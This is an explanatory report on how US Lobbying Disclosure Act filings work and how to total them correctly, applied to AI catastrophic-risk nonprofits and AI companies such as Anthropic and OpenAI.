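# What federal lobbying records show about AI extinction-risk advocates in Congress

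## What lobbying filings record and who must file them

An organization that pays people to lobby Congress usually has to register with Congress and report on that work every quarter. The registrations and reports are public. Nonprofits that warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction file them, as do companies that build AI. These records show a fair amount about who pays for lobbying and what it is about, but much less about what it achieves.

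Catastrophic-risk groups are nonprofits, such as the AI Policy Network, that lobby Congress to reduce the risk of extinction or other catastrophe from advanced AI. AI developers also lobby, and their spending has risen quickly. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic spent $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, up from $560,000. Large technology companies with other businesses besides AI can outspend both. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) put Google's total for the second quarter at $3.57 million and OpenAI's at $1.2 million, a record for OpenAI. Trade groups lobby for many companies at once. The filing lists the group as the client, and most member companies can stay unnamed.

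Lobbying figures measure paid activity directed at Congress. They do not show whether that activity changed what Congress did, though writers on lobbying easily confuse the two. In *Generative Influence*, the consumer-advocacy nonprofit Public Citizen counted more than 3,500 lobbyists who reported work on AI issues in 2025, including data centers and autonomous vehicles. They made up a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Public Citizen also holds that the surge "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but the count alone cannot establish this, because Congress may have had other reasons not to regulate. The totals can also hide influence, since a group with only two lobbyists may have persuaded the one senator who wrote the bill.

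### The law behind the filings

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires the filings. Congress tightened it in 2007 with the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act, which replaced twice-yearly reports with quarterly ones and added a separate report on political contributions. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House collect the filings and publish joint instructions for filers. The current edition, the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), is the most practical account of the rules, though it does not have the force of law. The two officers can review and query filings, but the U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia enforces the law.

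The basic unit is the lobbying contact, which is an oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about legislation, policy or certain other federal decisions, with some exceptions. In Congress, the covered officials are the members, the elected officers of each chamber, and the staff of members, committees and leaders. An email to a junior legislative assistant therefore counts just as a meeting with a senator does. The executive branch list is narrower, consisting mainly of the president, the vice president, White House staff, political appointees and senior military officers.

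"Lobbying activities" include lobbying contacts and the research, planning and drafting behind them, if the people doing that work intended it for use in such contacts at the time. The organization that files is the registrant, and the organization it lobbies for is the client. An organization that lobbies with its own staff is both registrant and client.

### Who has to register

For an organization with its own staff, the test starts with whether any employee is a lobbyist. To count as one, an employee must have made more than one lobbying contact, or taken a job that involves making more than one, and must also spend at least 20 percent of their time on lobbying activities over any three-month period. Two calls on the same day to different officials count as more than one contact, and so, as a rule, do conversations with one official on two different days.

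An organization that employs a lobbyist must register if its lobbying expenses for the quarter exceed $16,000, or if it expects them to. For a lobbying firm, the 20 percent is measured against the time a person spends on one particular client, however little that is, and the financial threshold is income from that client above $3,500 a quarter. These amounts took effect on January 1, 2025, replacing the thresholds of $14,000 and $3,000 that applied in 2023 and 2024. The Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* gives January 2029 as the date of the next adjustment. The registrant must file within 45 days of taking on someone to make contacts or of that person's second contact, whichever is earlier.

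Take an invented nonprofit with three employees that wants Congress to pay for safety tests of AI models. Their lobbying work in one quarter looks like this:

| Employee | Lobbying contacts | Share of work time on lobbying | Cost of that time | Lobbyist under the LDA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy director | 12 | 30% | $12,000 | Yes |
| Researcher | 0 | 40% | $8,000 | No |
| Executive director | 2 | 5% | $2,000 | No |

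Only the policy director meets both conditions. The researcher spends more of the week on lobbying than anyone else, writing the memos that the policy director takes to meetings, but never contacts an official. The executive director spoke to two Senate offices but did little other lobbying work. The policy director's time alone costs less than the $16,000 threshold, but the threshold applies to the cost of everyone's lobbying work, which is $22,000. The nonprofit must therefore register. It will list one lobbyist and report expenses of $20,000, since filers round to the nearest $10,000.

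Suppose the policy director hands some meetings to the executive director and now spends 15 percent of their time on lobbying, while the executive director stays under 20 percent. No one at the nonprofit is a lobbyist any more, so it need not register, however much it spends. The Clerk of the House gives a similar example of a law firm where one lawyer makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying, while a colleague spends 25 percent but makes no contacts. The firm need not register, even if its lobbying income from the client is above the threshold. Some organizations whose staff talk to Congress are therefore missing from the public record, and small nonprofits with part-time advocates are probably common among them.

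If the nonprofit had hired an outside firm and employed no lobbyist itself, the firm would file the reports. The nonprofit would appear only as the firm's client, so a search of registrants alone would not find it.

### The registration form

The registration form, the LD-1, is short. Skyline Capitol, a Washington lobbying firm, registered the AI Policy Network as a client effective April 15, 2025. Its *Lobbying Registration* (2025) describes the client's business only as "Non-profit social welfare organization". The form lists three lobbyists with their former government jobs, one issue code, and one sentence on what they expected to lobby about. That sentence mentions "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people).

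On the LD-1, the registrant must also disclose any other organization that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter toward the lobbying and takes an active part in planning or supervising it. Donating money does not count as taking an active part, so a foundation can pay for most of a nonprofit's lobbying without being listed, as long as it leaves the decisions to the nonprofit. Separate lines cover foreign entities that own, direct or finance the client.

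### The quarterly report, field by field

The LD-2, the quarterly activity report, provides most of the information available from the system. The AI Policy Network's *Lobbying Report* (2026) is a good example. It covers the first quarter of 2026, and the network signed it on April 20.

The first substantial entry is the dollar amount. A lobbying firm reports its income from the client. An organization with its own lobbyists, such as the network, reports its expenses, including payments to outside firms. If the amount is below $5,000, the filer ticks a box. For $5,000 or more, it gives a good-faith estimate to the nearest $10,000, using one of three accounting methods. The $1.56 million that Fortune reported for Anthropic is this kind of estimate.

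The dollar amount on a quarterly filing is a single total, and the form has no place to divide it by issue or bill. This hardly matters for a nonprofit that lobbies on one subject, but it matters a good deal for a company that lobbies on several. Axios reported that Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 included Defense Department procurement, funding for an Energy Department program and AI in health care. Nobody outside the company can tell from the filing how much of the money went to safety rules.

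Filers next choose three-letter codes for general issue areas from a fixed list. The network used four: DEF for defense, TRD for trade, BUD for the budget and SCI for science and technology. None is specific to AI, so a search by code alone will miss relevant filings and return many irrelevant ones. Filers also have some freedom in which code they choose for an issue. Skyline Capitol had filed the network's concerns under INT, the code for intelligence, and the network itself listed a bill about AI's effect on jobs under trade.

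The filer describes the specific issues under each code in its own words, and this free text is the most useful field to search. The network named 14 bills there. Seven are under trade, nearly all about export controls and advanced chips. The five under science include the AI Risk Evaluation Act and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and the two under defense are the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act and the AI Guardrails Act of 2026. The budget entry has no bill number and concerns money for research on AI alignment and control (getting AI systems to do what people intend, and containing those that do not) and for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works on testing AI.

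Three of the four entries open with the sentence about uncontrolled superintelligence, word for word as Skyline Capitol had written it a year earlier. The sentence leaves no doubt that the network is a catastrophic-risk group, but it is weak evidence of what the network's lobbyists discussed that winter, because filers can copy such text from one quarter to the next.

The Clerk and the Secretary tell filers that a bill number by itself is not an adequate description, because a reader should be able to understand the issue from the report alone. In practice, filers follow this guidance loosely. For example, the budget entry in the AI Policy Network's second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) ends with four bill numbers and no titles, so a reader has to look up the bills and guess which provisions the network cared about.

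The filer then ticks the chambers of Congress and the federal agencies that its lobbyists contacted. The network ticked the Senate and the House under every code and did not tick any agency. The form doesn't record which offices within a chamber were contacted, or how many, so one call to one House office produces the same tick as a campaign across 200 of them.

Each issue code's section ends with a list of the lobbyists and any covered government post they held in the 20 years before they first lobbied for the client. The network listed the same six people all four times. Chris Stewart served in the House from 2013 to 2023, and Clay White and Liam Anderson both worked for him there. Shaun Taylor was deputy chief of staff to Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican. The other two come from Democratic offices. Ethan Saxon was chief of staff to Representative Sherrill, and Carrie Adams worked for Nancy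 Pelosi and for Senators Schumer and Fetterman. By the second quarter the network had added another former congressman, Anderson Ferguson, who left the House in 2025. A reader can guess from these job histories which offices would readily take a lobbyist's call, but the list doesn't show which offices the lobbyists contacted.

A registrant lists every lobbyist who did any lobbying work in the quarter, including those who contacted no one. Employees who met members of Congress are left off if they don't meet the definition of a lobbyist. The Clerk of the House gives the example of a defense contractor's chief executive who flies to Washington to press an official about a contract. The company must count the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary as lobbying expenses, but it does not report the executive's name. The same treatment could apply to the chief executive of an AI company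 who makes such a trip to Capitol Hill.

Skyline Capitol's registration lists three lobbyists, Stewart, White and Anderson. A year later, all three also appeared on the network's own report, which should list only the network's employees. They may hold both jobs. Adding up lobbyists across filings without comparing names would count them more than once.

The remaining fields cover foreign interests, changes since the previous report and, since 2018, lobbyists' convictions for bribery, fraud and similar offenses. In April, the network used the field for changes to drop homeland security from its issue areas.

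### Political contributions

Each registrant and each listed lobbyist must file a separate LD-203 report on political money twice a year, even if they gave nothing. Filers report contributions totaling at least $200 in the half-year to any one federal candidate, party committee or leadership PAC (a fund through which a politician supports colleagues). They also report certain payments for events honoring officials, and donations to presidential libraries and inaugural committees. Each filer certifies that they know the House and Senate gift and travel rules and have not knowingly broken them.

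The LD-203 lists sitting members of Congress by name as recipients of contributions. A listed contribution does not show that a meeting took place, and the form does not connect the money to any bill.

### What the forms do not ask

None of the three forms has a line for the members or staff a lobbyist met, the dates, or the number of contacts. The Clerk of the House gives the example of a lobbyist who works almost full time for a client from January to March, then makes a single contact between April and June. The firm must report that lobbyist in both quarters. The two reports could list the same name, issues and chamber, and differ only in the dollar figure.

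The form also has no line for the filer's position. The AI Policy Network listed the AI Risk Evaluation Act and probably supports it, since the network exists to reduce such risks. But an AI company could file an identical entry whether it wanted the bill passed, defeated, or amended. Filers may state their position in the free text but don't have to, so a count of organizations that lobbied on a bill can easily mix supporters with opponents.

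### When the reports arrive

Quarterly reports are due on April 20, July 20, October 20 and January 20, or on the next business day if the date falls on a weekend or holiday. Contribution reports are due on January 30 and July 30. The Clerk and the Secretary cannot grant extensions. A registrant must keep filing until it formally terminates its registration. It ticks a "no activity" box for any quarter without lobbying, so a series of reports does not prove that it lobbied continuously.

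The delay is long enough to matter while Congress is debating a bill. A meeting on July 1 may not be reflected in public filings until October 20, and a registrant can wait until its next quarterly report to name a new lobbyist, weeks after that person has started contacting officials. As of early December 2026, the most recent deadline was October 20, for third-quarter reports. Reports on lobbying since the start of October are due on January 20, 2027.

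## How to add up an organization's filings without counting money twice

No single filing shows how much an organization spent on lobbying in a year. A researcher has to collect the quarterly reports, often from several registrants, and decide which to add together. It is easy to count the same dollar twice or miss most of the reports, and published totals for AI groups and companies have included both mistakes.

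### Finding every report

LDA.gov, the official database, can be searched by registrant and by client. Searching for the organization as a registrant finds the reports on its own staff. Searching for it as a client should find those reports and the ones from outside firms, because an organization that files for its own staff is listed as its own client. But a client search can miss some reports, because each registrant enters its client's name separately and the database keeps a separate client record for each pairing. For example, Fierce Government Relations, which began lobbying for Anthropic in November 2025, lists its client as "Anthropic", while Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, which began about six weeks later, lists "Anthropic, PBC".

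This splitting probably explains why Congress.wiki, an aggregator of congressional data, lists $240,000 across four filings for "Anthropic, PBC", with Aquia Group as its only lobbying firm. That total omits the company's own reports, which run to millions of dollars.

Control AI, a catastrophic-risk group, is harder to follow because the organization changed. The lobbying firm Chamber Hill Strategies reported $20,000 of income for the first quarter of 2024 from a UK-based client called "Control AI" (U.S. Senate, 2024). The firm entered the same description under five issue codes. The description mentions AI, deepfakes and national security, and its four example bills all concern deepfakes or the use of people's likenesses. A search for "extinction" or "superintelligence" would not find it.

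An American organization, Control AI US, Inc., later registered in Washington to report lobbying by its own staff. Since March 2026 it has also been a client of Nathan Morrison, who registered under his own name at the same street address. A search for the American name therefore misses the 2024 filings, and a search of registrants alone misses Chamber Hill and Morrison. The safest approach is to search for the shortest distinctive part of the name, then search for each variant that turns up.

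Whether to include the British and American bodies in one total is a matter of judgment. Under the Clerk of the House's guidance, legally separate parents and subsidiaries each assess their own duty to register. Someone tracking a campaign over several years could reasonably combine the two bodies' figures, as long as they said so.

Client names can also contain two organizations. When one lobbying firm hires another to help with a client, the second firm lists its client as the first firm "on behalf of" the organization that wanted the lobbying. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits lobbying reports for Congress every year. Of the 101 quarterly reports it sampled for *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), five have such a client, for example "Bockorny Group, Inc. on behalf of Medgene Labs". The first firm has to report its gross income from the client, including costs it passes on,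 so that figure should already include the second firm's fee.

### Amendments and terminations

A registrant that finds a mistake files an amended report, and both versions stay in the database. For example, LegiList, a site that lists filings by registrant, shows two reports from Anthropic for the second quarter of 2025. The original lists $910,000 in expenses and the amendment lists $920,000. The amendment replaces the original, so only the $920,000 belongs in the total. Adding both would overstate the year's expenses by $910,000.

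Totals can change months after the deadline. Filers amended nine of the 101 reports in GAO's sample after GAO told them of the review or of possible errors. Anyone who publishes a total should give the date they downloaded the filings.

A registrant that stops lobbying marks its final quarterly report as a termination and gives the date. That report still counts toward the total, since it covers the money up to that date. In one record published by the U.S. Senate (2025), the firm Continental Strategy ended a registration on June 30, 2025 and reported $80,000 of income for that quarter. If reports stop without a termination, the registrant may have failed to file, so the missing quarter should not be recorded as zero.

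Reports with the "no activity" box ticked need checking too, because they can still include income. The Clerk of the House gives the example of a firm that received $3,500 to monitor an issue on which nothing happened. The firm ticks the box but still reports the income as "less than $5,000".

### Money that appears in two reports

Once the reports are complete and current, the main mistake to avoid is adding an organization's in-house reports to those of its outside firms. Under guidance from the Clerk of the House, in-house expenses include every payment to an outside firm, even if the firm files its own reports. The firm then reports the same payment as income. Both filings are correct, but adding the two figures counts the fee twice.

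To avoid double counting, the total is calculated separately for each quarter. If the organization filed an in-house report that quarter, the total is the expenses on that report, and the outside firms' income is not added. If it filed no in-house report, the total is the income that all its outside firms reported. Applying this rule by year would give the wrong total whenever an organization hired its first in-house lobbyist partway through the year. Both cases apply to Control AI. Chamber Hill's $20,000 counts in full, because the British client had no in-house report that could include it. Morrison's 2026 fees should already be included in the expenses of Control AI US.

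The firms' reports are still useful for checking an organization's in-house figure. That figure should be larger than the fees its outside firms reported, since it covers those fees and the cost of its own staff. If it is smaller, the organization probably left the fees out, though someone else may have paid the firm. A lobbying firm must report payments from any source for work on the client's behalf, and a donor's direct payment might never pass through the client's accounts.

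Trade group dues can also be counted more than once. A company with its own lobbyists has to ask each association it belongs to what share of its dues pays for lobbying, and include that share in its own expenses. The association reports the same money when it spends it, and if the money goes to an outside firm, the firm reports it too. One dollar of dues can appear in three reports. Adding up the spending reported by every AI company and trade group will overstate what the industry spent, and the filings don't show by how much, because the quarterly form has no separate line for dues.

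### The AI Policy Network in 2025

Legis1, a site that summarizes filings by machine, put the AI Policy Network's lobbying for the first three quarters of 2025 at $349,000. It added $264,000 from the network's in-house reports to $85,000 reported by Skyline Capitol, the outside firm. Both registrations took effect on April 15, so the total covers less than six months.

If the network followed the guidance, the $264,000 already includes Skyline Capitol's $85,000. In that case, the network spent $264,000 in total, including $179,000 on its own staff and other costs, and the published figure is about a third too high.

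The larger figure would be right only if the network had left its payments to Skyline Capitol out of its own reports. The form can't rule this out, because it gives expenses as a single sum. But $264,000 is the better estimate, since the larger one assumes the network broke the filing rules. A researcher should still check both components against the LD-2s before quoting either total. The $124,000 that Legis1 gives for the network's third quarter isn't rounded to the nearest $10,000, which is odd for an LD-2, though not unheard of. For example, a record published by the U.S. Senate (2026) shows Continental Strategy reporting income of $36,667.

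### Anthropic's third quarter of 2025

The same Legis1 article describes Anthropic as a competitor of the network and puts its lobbying spending for the third quarter of 2025 at $90,000. That is apparently the amount one outside firm reported. A separate Legis1 article and LegiList both put Anthropic's in-house spending for that quarter at $1,010,000. A reader of the first article would wrongly conclude that the network outspent Anthropic, $124,000 to $90,000, when Anthropic spent about eight times as much as the network.

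A higher figure for the quarter is also in circulation. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts it at $1.18 million, which is $170,000 more than the in-house report. The newspaper's other quarterly figures are too high as well:

| Quarter | Anthropic's in-house report | Washington Examiner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | $100,000 | $180,000 | $80,000 |
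| Third quarter of 2025 | $1,010,000 | $1,180,000 | $170,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $840,000 | $1,100,000 | $260,000 |

The most likely explanation is that the newspaper added the outside firms' income each time. The gap is widest in the fourth quarter of 2025, when Fierce Government Relations and Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid started working for the company. Proving this explanation would require the firms' own reports.

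Double counting also distorts the trend, since an error repeated every quarter does not necessarily cancel out. The Examiner reported growth of 511 percent from the first of these quarters to the last, but the in-house reports show 740 percent. Its figures also show a drop of 7 percent at the end of 2025, while the in-house reports show a drop of 17 percent.

The largest overstatement comes from counting both a report and its amendment, then adding outside firms' fees that the in-house totals already include. Legis1 credited Anthropic with $4.94 million since March 2023, with $3.92 million in-house and $1.02 million through outside firms. LegiList's in-house quarters through September 2025 add up to $3.92 million only if both versions of the second quarter of 2025 are counted. Counting only the amended version brings the sum to $3.01 million. Most of the $1.02 million should also be dropped,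 because Anthropic's own reports cover outside fees from 2024 onward. That leaves only the 2023 spending on outside firms, before the first in-house report, which the Washington Examiner puts at $210,000. The corrected total is about $3.22 million, roughly a third less than the published one.

The four in-house reports for 2025, with the amendment, total $3.13 million. Axios reported $3.1 million for the year, which is consistent with a count that excludes the outside firms' reports.

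### Rounding

Because of rounding, each report can be off by up to $5,000 in either direction. For Anthropic this is trivial, at most $20,000 on a yearly total of more than $3 million, but it matters more for small groups. Chamber Hill's $20,000 could be anything from $15,000 to just under $25,000. A firm that earns $5,700 from a client reports $10,000, while one that earns $4,900 ticks a box and gives no amount.

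A spending total for small organizations should be a range, because each "less than $5,000" entry could be anywhere between zero and $5,000. A $10,000 difference between two groups in one quarter means very little.

### Accounting methods

An organization's choice among the three accounting methods can change the reported amount far more than rounding does.

| Method | Who may use it | What the amount covers |
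|---|---|---|
| A | Any organization with its own lobbyists | Lobbying of federal officials, as the LDA defines it |
| B | Charities that report lobbying costs to the Internal Revenue Service | Lobbying as tax law defines it for charities |
| C | Companies, trade associations and others under the tax rules on deducting lobbying costs | Lobbying as those rules define it |

Unlike the LDA definition, the definitions of lobbying in tax law include lobbying state governments and "grassroots" lobbying, which means urging the public to contact officials. An organization that chooses Method B or C must report the full amount it would report for tax purposes, and the Clerk of the House doesn't allow it to subtract the state and grassroots parts.

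Suppose a charity spends $40,000 on meetings with congressional offices, $30,000 on lobbying state legislators and $100,000 on advertisements that ask voters to call their senators. It would report only the $40,000 under Method A, but all $170,000 under Method B. Comparing its Method B total with a company's Method A total would make the charity's direct lobbying of Congress look more than four times as large as it was.

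The tax definitions also cover fewer executive-branch officials, so an organization that uses them may list fewer lobbyists for its executive-branch work. All three methods use the LDA definitions for contacts with Congress. An organization that elects the tax definitions must use them for the whole calendar year, so a jump between December and January may reflect only a change of method. Anthropic used Method A for the first quarter of 2026.

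Organizations that use Method A also estimate in different ways. The Clerk's guidance lets an organization ask its professional staff what share of their time went to lobbying and apply the average to its budget. It also lets an organization report the whole budget of its Washington office, plus any lobbying costs from elsewhere, if it believes in good faith that this is close to the true amount. Two companies with similar lobbying operations could therefore properly report different amounts.

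### What the federal audit found

These totals are reliable only if filers report honestly and with some care. The best available test is GAO's nineteenth audit, published in June 2026. GAO drew 101 reports at random from 71,497, about 25 from each quarter between July 2024 and June 2025. It left out reports with no lobbying activity or with less than $5,000, since they contain little to verify. Its staff interviewed the filers or their representatives and asked for documents to support each entry.

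Filers had documents for their income or expenses for an estimated 94 percent of reports. In about 2 percent of those, the reported amount differed from the documents by $10,000 or more. The margin of error is up to 10 percentage points because the sample is small, but the result is in line with earlier years and suggests that filers have records for most of the dollar figures.

The audit is weaker evidence on double counting because only 11 of the 101 reports come from an organization lobbying for itself, and only those could include or omit an outside firm's fees. GAO does not separately report how many of the 11 included them.

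Filers could document other entries less often. They had records of lobbying the Senate for 84 percent of the reports that mentioned it, and of lobbying the House for 82 percent. They could document every listed lobbyist for 80 percent of reports. The law does not require filers to keep these records, so a missing document does not prove that an entry is false.

In the same audit, GAO also checked whether reports properly disclosed lobbyists' former government jobs. It searched lobbying firms' websites and LegiStorm, a database of congressional staff, and asked filers about anything missing. It estimated that 22 percent of reports may not have properly disclosed these jobs, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points. A count of former congressional staff hired by AI groups and companies is therefore likely to be too low if it relies on the filings.

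Such a count can also be wrong when everyone has followed the rules, because a registrant has to disclose a lobbyist's former government posts only once for each client. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* for the third quarter of 2025 lists no former posts for its four lobbyists. All four had held some, according to LegiList, which collects them from across the company's filings. To find these posts, a researcher has to check the registration or the first report that names each lobbyist.

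### What happens to registrants that do not file

When a report is missing, the Secretary of the Senate or the Clerk of the House writes to the registrant. If the registrant doesn't answer adequately within 60 days, they refer the case to the U.S. Attorney. They made 12,391 referrals for filing years 2016 through 2025. That is about 1,200 a year, equal to roughly 1 percent of the quarterly and contribution reports that lobbyists file.

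By December 2025, the registrants or lobbyists had filed the missing reports in about 46 percent of these cases. In around 10 percent, the U.S. Attorney's office classified them as impossible to locate, and most of the other cases were still open. Many of the open cases probably involve no unreported lobbying. Officials told GAO that a large number concern contribution reports from individuals who no longer lobby for the firm involved.

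Enforcement consists mostly of reminders, and in 2025 the office began emailing late filers automatically. It has one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals for this work, with prosecutors available when needed. The law allows civil fines of up to $200,000 and, for corrupt violations, up to five years in prison. Officials reported no civil or criminal action against a lobbyist in 2025.

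The referrals concern missing reports, so they don't measure how many organizations should have registered but never did. The law doesn't require GAO to look for such organizations or to check whether registrants reported all their lobbying.

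## What the catastrophic-risk groups reported

No official list of catastrophic-risk groups exists, and the LDA forms have no box to identify them. Anyone adding up their lobbying must choose which organizations to include, and that choice can change the total more than the accounting method does. Including one nonprofit, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), could roughly triple the known figure for 2025.

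### Who belongs on the list

A workable rule is to put a nonprofit that lobbies Congress about AI on the core list if its main stated purpose is to prevent extinction or other catastrophe. The wide list adds groups for which catastrophe is one concern among several. Both lists exclude companies, including Anthropic, which also warns of catastrophe but sells AI and lobbies on behalf of its own business.

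The free text in a group's filings helps check its stated purpose but can mislead when read alone. Control AI exists to prevent extinction, but Chamber Hill Strategies described its work for the group in 2024 in terms of deepfakes. The short client descriptions in the LDA database are often no more informative. They identify the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Center for AI Policy as little more than nonprofits with a social welfare purpose.

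Keyword searches don't solve the problem. For *Feeling the Elephant*, the blogger cainhillier collected AI-related filings from the Senate's database and found that lobbyists use "safety" both for protecting children from harmful content and for keeping AI systems under control. A search for preemption (federal measures that override state laws) was even less useful. Nearly all the results were irrelevant, because most of the earlier filings that mention preemption concern financial institutions.

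The rule gives these results for the groups with known filings:

| Group | List | First known registration | Purpose or issue text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Core | Before 2023 | Reducing large-scale risks from powerful technologies |
| Center for AI Policy | Core | July 2023 | Laws against catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Core | September 2023 | Reducing "societal-scale risks" from AI |
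| Control AI | Core | February 2024 | Preventing extinction from superintelligence |
| AI Policy Network | Core | April 2025 | Preparing the government for powerful AI |
| Palisade Research | Core | August 2025 | Research on loss of control and existential risk |
| American Security Fund | Wide only | September 2023 | AI safety and biosecurity |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Wide only | March 2024 | "Responsible governance" of AI |
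| Encode | Wide only | March 2025 | State AI laws, online abuse, defense |
| Alliance for Secure AI Action | Wide only | October 2025 | Public education about advanced AI |

Four of the core groups are easy to identify as catastrophic-risk advocates. Palisade Research, which studies whether AI systems can escape human control, named existential risk in its client description. The AI Policy Network's filings refer to uncontrolled superintelligence. ControlAI holds that building superintelligence would risk human extinction. The Center for AI Policy said its mission was to urge Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. It worried most about bioweapons, "intelligence explosions" (AI rapidly building better AI) and people gradually losing power to AI systems.

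The Center for AI Safety Action Fund belongs on the core list, though its case is less obvious. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a profile in a database of nonprofits, gives its purpose as promoting policies that reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI. That phrase could cover mass unemployment or disinformation, but it also appears in the 2023 statement organized by the fund's sister organization, the Center for AI Safety, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

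The Future of Life Institute is harder to classify because it also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology, and its client description mentions only "transformative technology". It belongs on the core list because its main purpose is preventing catastrophe: its stated mission is to steer such technology away from extreme, large-scale risks. AI is also the subject of its best-known campaign, the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems. A stricter rule that included only groups working solely on AI would move the institute, and about a third of the core list's known spending for 2025, to the wide list.

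Encode, a student-founded AI policy group, is on the wide list because it reported lobbying in the second quarter of 2025 to add policies on reducing the risk of weapons of mass destruction to some of the Defense Department's purchasing rules (U.S. Senate, 2025). It also reported lobbying on preemption and the Take It Down Act, which concerns intimate images posted without the subject's consent, but neither issue has much to do with extinction. It listed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and both chambers of Congress among the bodies it contacted.

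ARI is the largest of the ten groups, but the case for including it is the weakest. It reported lobbying on "the responsible governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies" (U.S. Senate, 2024), a description that almost any organization in the field could use. Legis1 places it between companies that want light rules and advocates who warn of existential risk. More specific evidence comes from ARI's lobbying on the 2025 spending bill that funds the Commerce Department, whose standards agency then housed the government's AI Safety Institute. ARI has also campaigned publicly for testing the most advanced models. This is enough to put ARI on the wide list, but any total that includes it should come with a second total that leaves it out.

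The Alliance for Secure AI Action says it educates the public about the implications of advanced AI. Its first quarterly *Lobbying Report* lists bills on chip exports, job losses and children's use of chatbots, along with the annual defense bill. The list doesn't show whether the group is worried about losing control of AI.

The American Security Fund is easy to miss because its name doesn't mention AI. In a record published by the U.S. Senate (2025), its lobbying firm, Allegiance Strategies, describes it as a "Nonprofit advocating for artificial intelligence safety and biosecurity". It has been a client since September 2023, longer than most of the better-known groups. Other organizations whose names don't mention AI may be missing from both lists.

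Two prominent groups, PauseAI US and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have no known LDA filings. PauseAI US campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, and the Institute, a California nonprofit, has warned of extinction from AI for about two decades. Both would belong on the core list if they filed. They could still contact Congress without filing, because volunteers and staff below the 20 percent threshold don't count as lobbyists. A name search should cover "PauseAI", "Pause AI" and "Machine Intelligence" under both registrants and clients.

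### Identifying reports that have no client name

Some print versions of quarterly reports on LDA.gov, including the AI Policy Network's for 2026, leave out the client's name and the dollar amount. Readers can still trace these reports by the number on line 5, which for the network is 401109519-66471. The first part identifies the registrant and the second the client. LDA.gov also has a programming interface that lets software request records directly. A request for client 66471 returns the network's name, its description and the date its registration took effect.

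Matching issue text can identify the wrong client. In July 2026, Skyline Capitol, the AI Policy Network's outside firm, signed a *Lobbying Report* for client 70987. The issue text is the same as the Alliance for Secure AI Action's from six months earlier, except that Skyline Capitol corrected the spelling of "artificial". The Alliance's own client number is 70111, but an organization has a different client number under each registrant, so client 70987 could still be the Alliance. Skyline Capitol is therefore probably the Alliance's outside firm, but only the record for 70987 can confirm it.

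The other case is less clear. In January 2026, lobbyist Gracey Roskam signed a *Lobbying Report* for client 68545. The report's text is nearly identical to the American Security Fund's, down to the order of the bills. She may work for the fund through another firm or have reused a list written for a different client. Adding her fees to the fund's total before checking the client number could credit the fund with another organization's lobbying.

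### What the groups wrote in the issue field

Of the groups whose issue text is known, only the AI Policy Network and the Center for AI Policy explicitly mention catastrophe. The center used the phrase "mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence" in seven of eight filings, according to Legis1. One filing also named a bill, the AI Labeling Act of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's filings list AI policy and related science and technology issues. A search for "catastrophic", "extinction" or "superintelligence" would therefore miss most of the organizations in the table.

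By contrast, the American Security Fund's report for the third quarter of 2025 lists 23 measures, including bills on children's social media use and on deceptive AI in elections. Twenty of them come from the previous Congress and had expired by January 2025, so nobody could have been lobbying for their passage that summer. Only the last three were pending, among them the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act and the Chip Security Act. The firm had apparently added new bills to the end of an old list. Counting all 23 as current lobbying would greatly exaggerate how many bills the fund's one lobbyist was working on.

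### How much they reported

Only four of the amounts below come directly from filings, and each of those covers a single quarter. An asterisk marks an amount that comes from another source or a calculation and still needs checking against the filings. A dash means the group had no known registration that year. The first six groups are the core list.

| Group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
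| Future of Life Institute | Up to $201,000* | Not known | $360,000* | Dentons, a law firm |
| Center for AI Policy | Mostly not known | $406,000, including late 2023* | $152,000, January to June* | Own staff; outside registrants at first |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $80,000* | $270,000* | $310,000* | Own staff; also Michael Best in 2025 |
| Control AI | – | $20,000, January to March | Not known | Outside registrants in 2024; own staff later |
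| AI Policy Network | – | – | $264,000, April to September* | Own staff and Skyline Capitol |
| Palisade Research | – | – | Not known | Own staff |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | – | $230,000, July to September; about $700,000 for the year* | $1.1 million to $2.1 million* | Own staff and outside firms |
| Encode | – | – | $50,000, April to June | Own staff |
| American Security Fund | Not known | Not known | $30,000, July to September | Allegiance Strategies |
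| Alliance for Secure AI Action | – | – | Not known | Own staff |

The figures for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund look plausible. It registered in September 2023 and, according to Cause IQ, had two employees and spent $139,139 that year. Lobbying costs of $80,000 would be more than half of that, which is reasonable for an organization set up partly to lobby. For 2025, Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* (2026) gives a total of $420,000, combining $310,000 in-house and $110,000 through the firm Michael Best. The in-house figure should already include the firm's fees, so the better total is $310,000. The wiki describes its number as verified in Senate records, but its automated check marked the claim unverifiable because the link led to a blank search form.

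Congress.wiki reports about $450,000 in lobbying by the Future of Life Institute through March 2026, all of it through Dentons. It lists five quarterly reports, four for 2025 and one for the first quarter of 2026. If the amounts were equal, each report was for about $90,000, and the 2025 total was about $360,000. That matches the annual figure in the table, although both numbers may come from the same filings.

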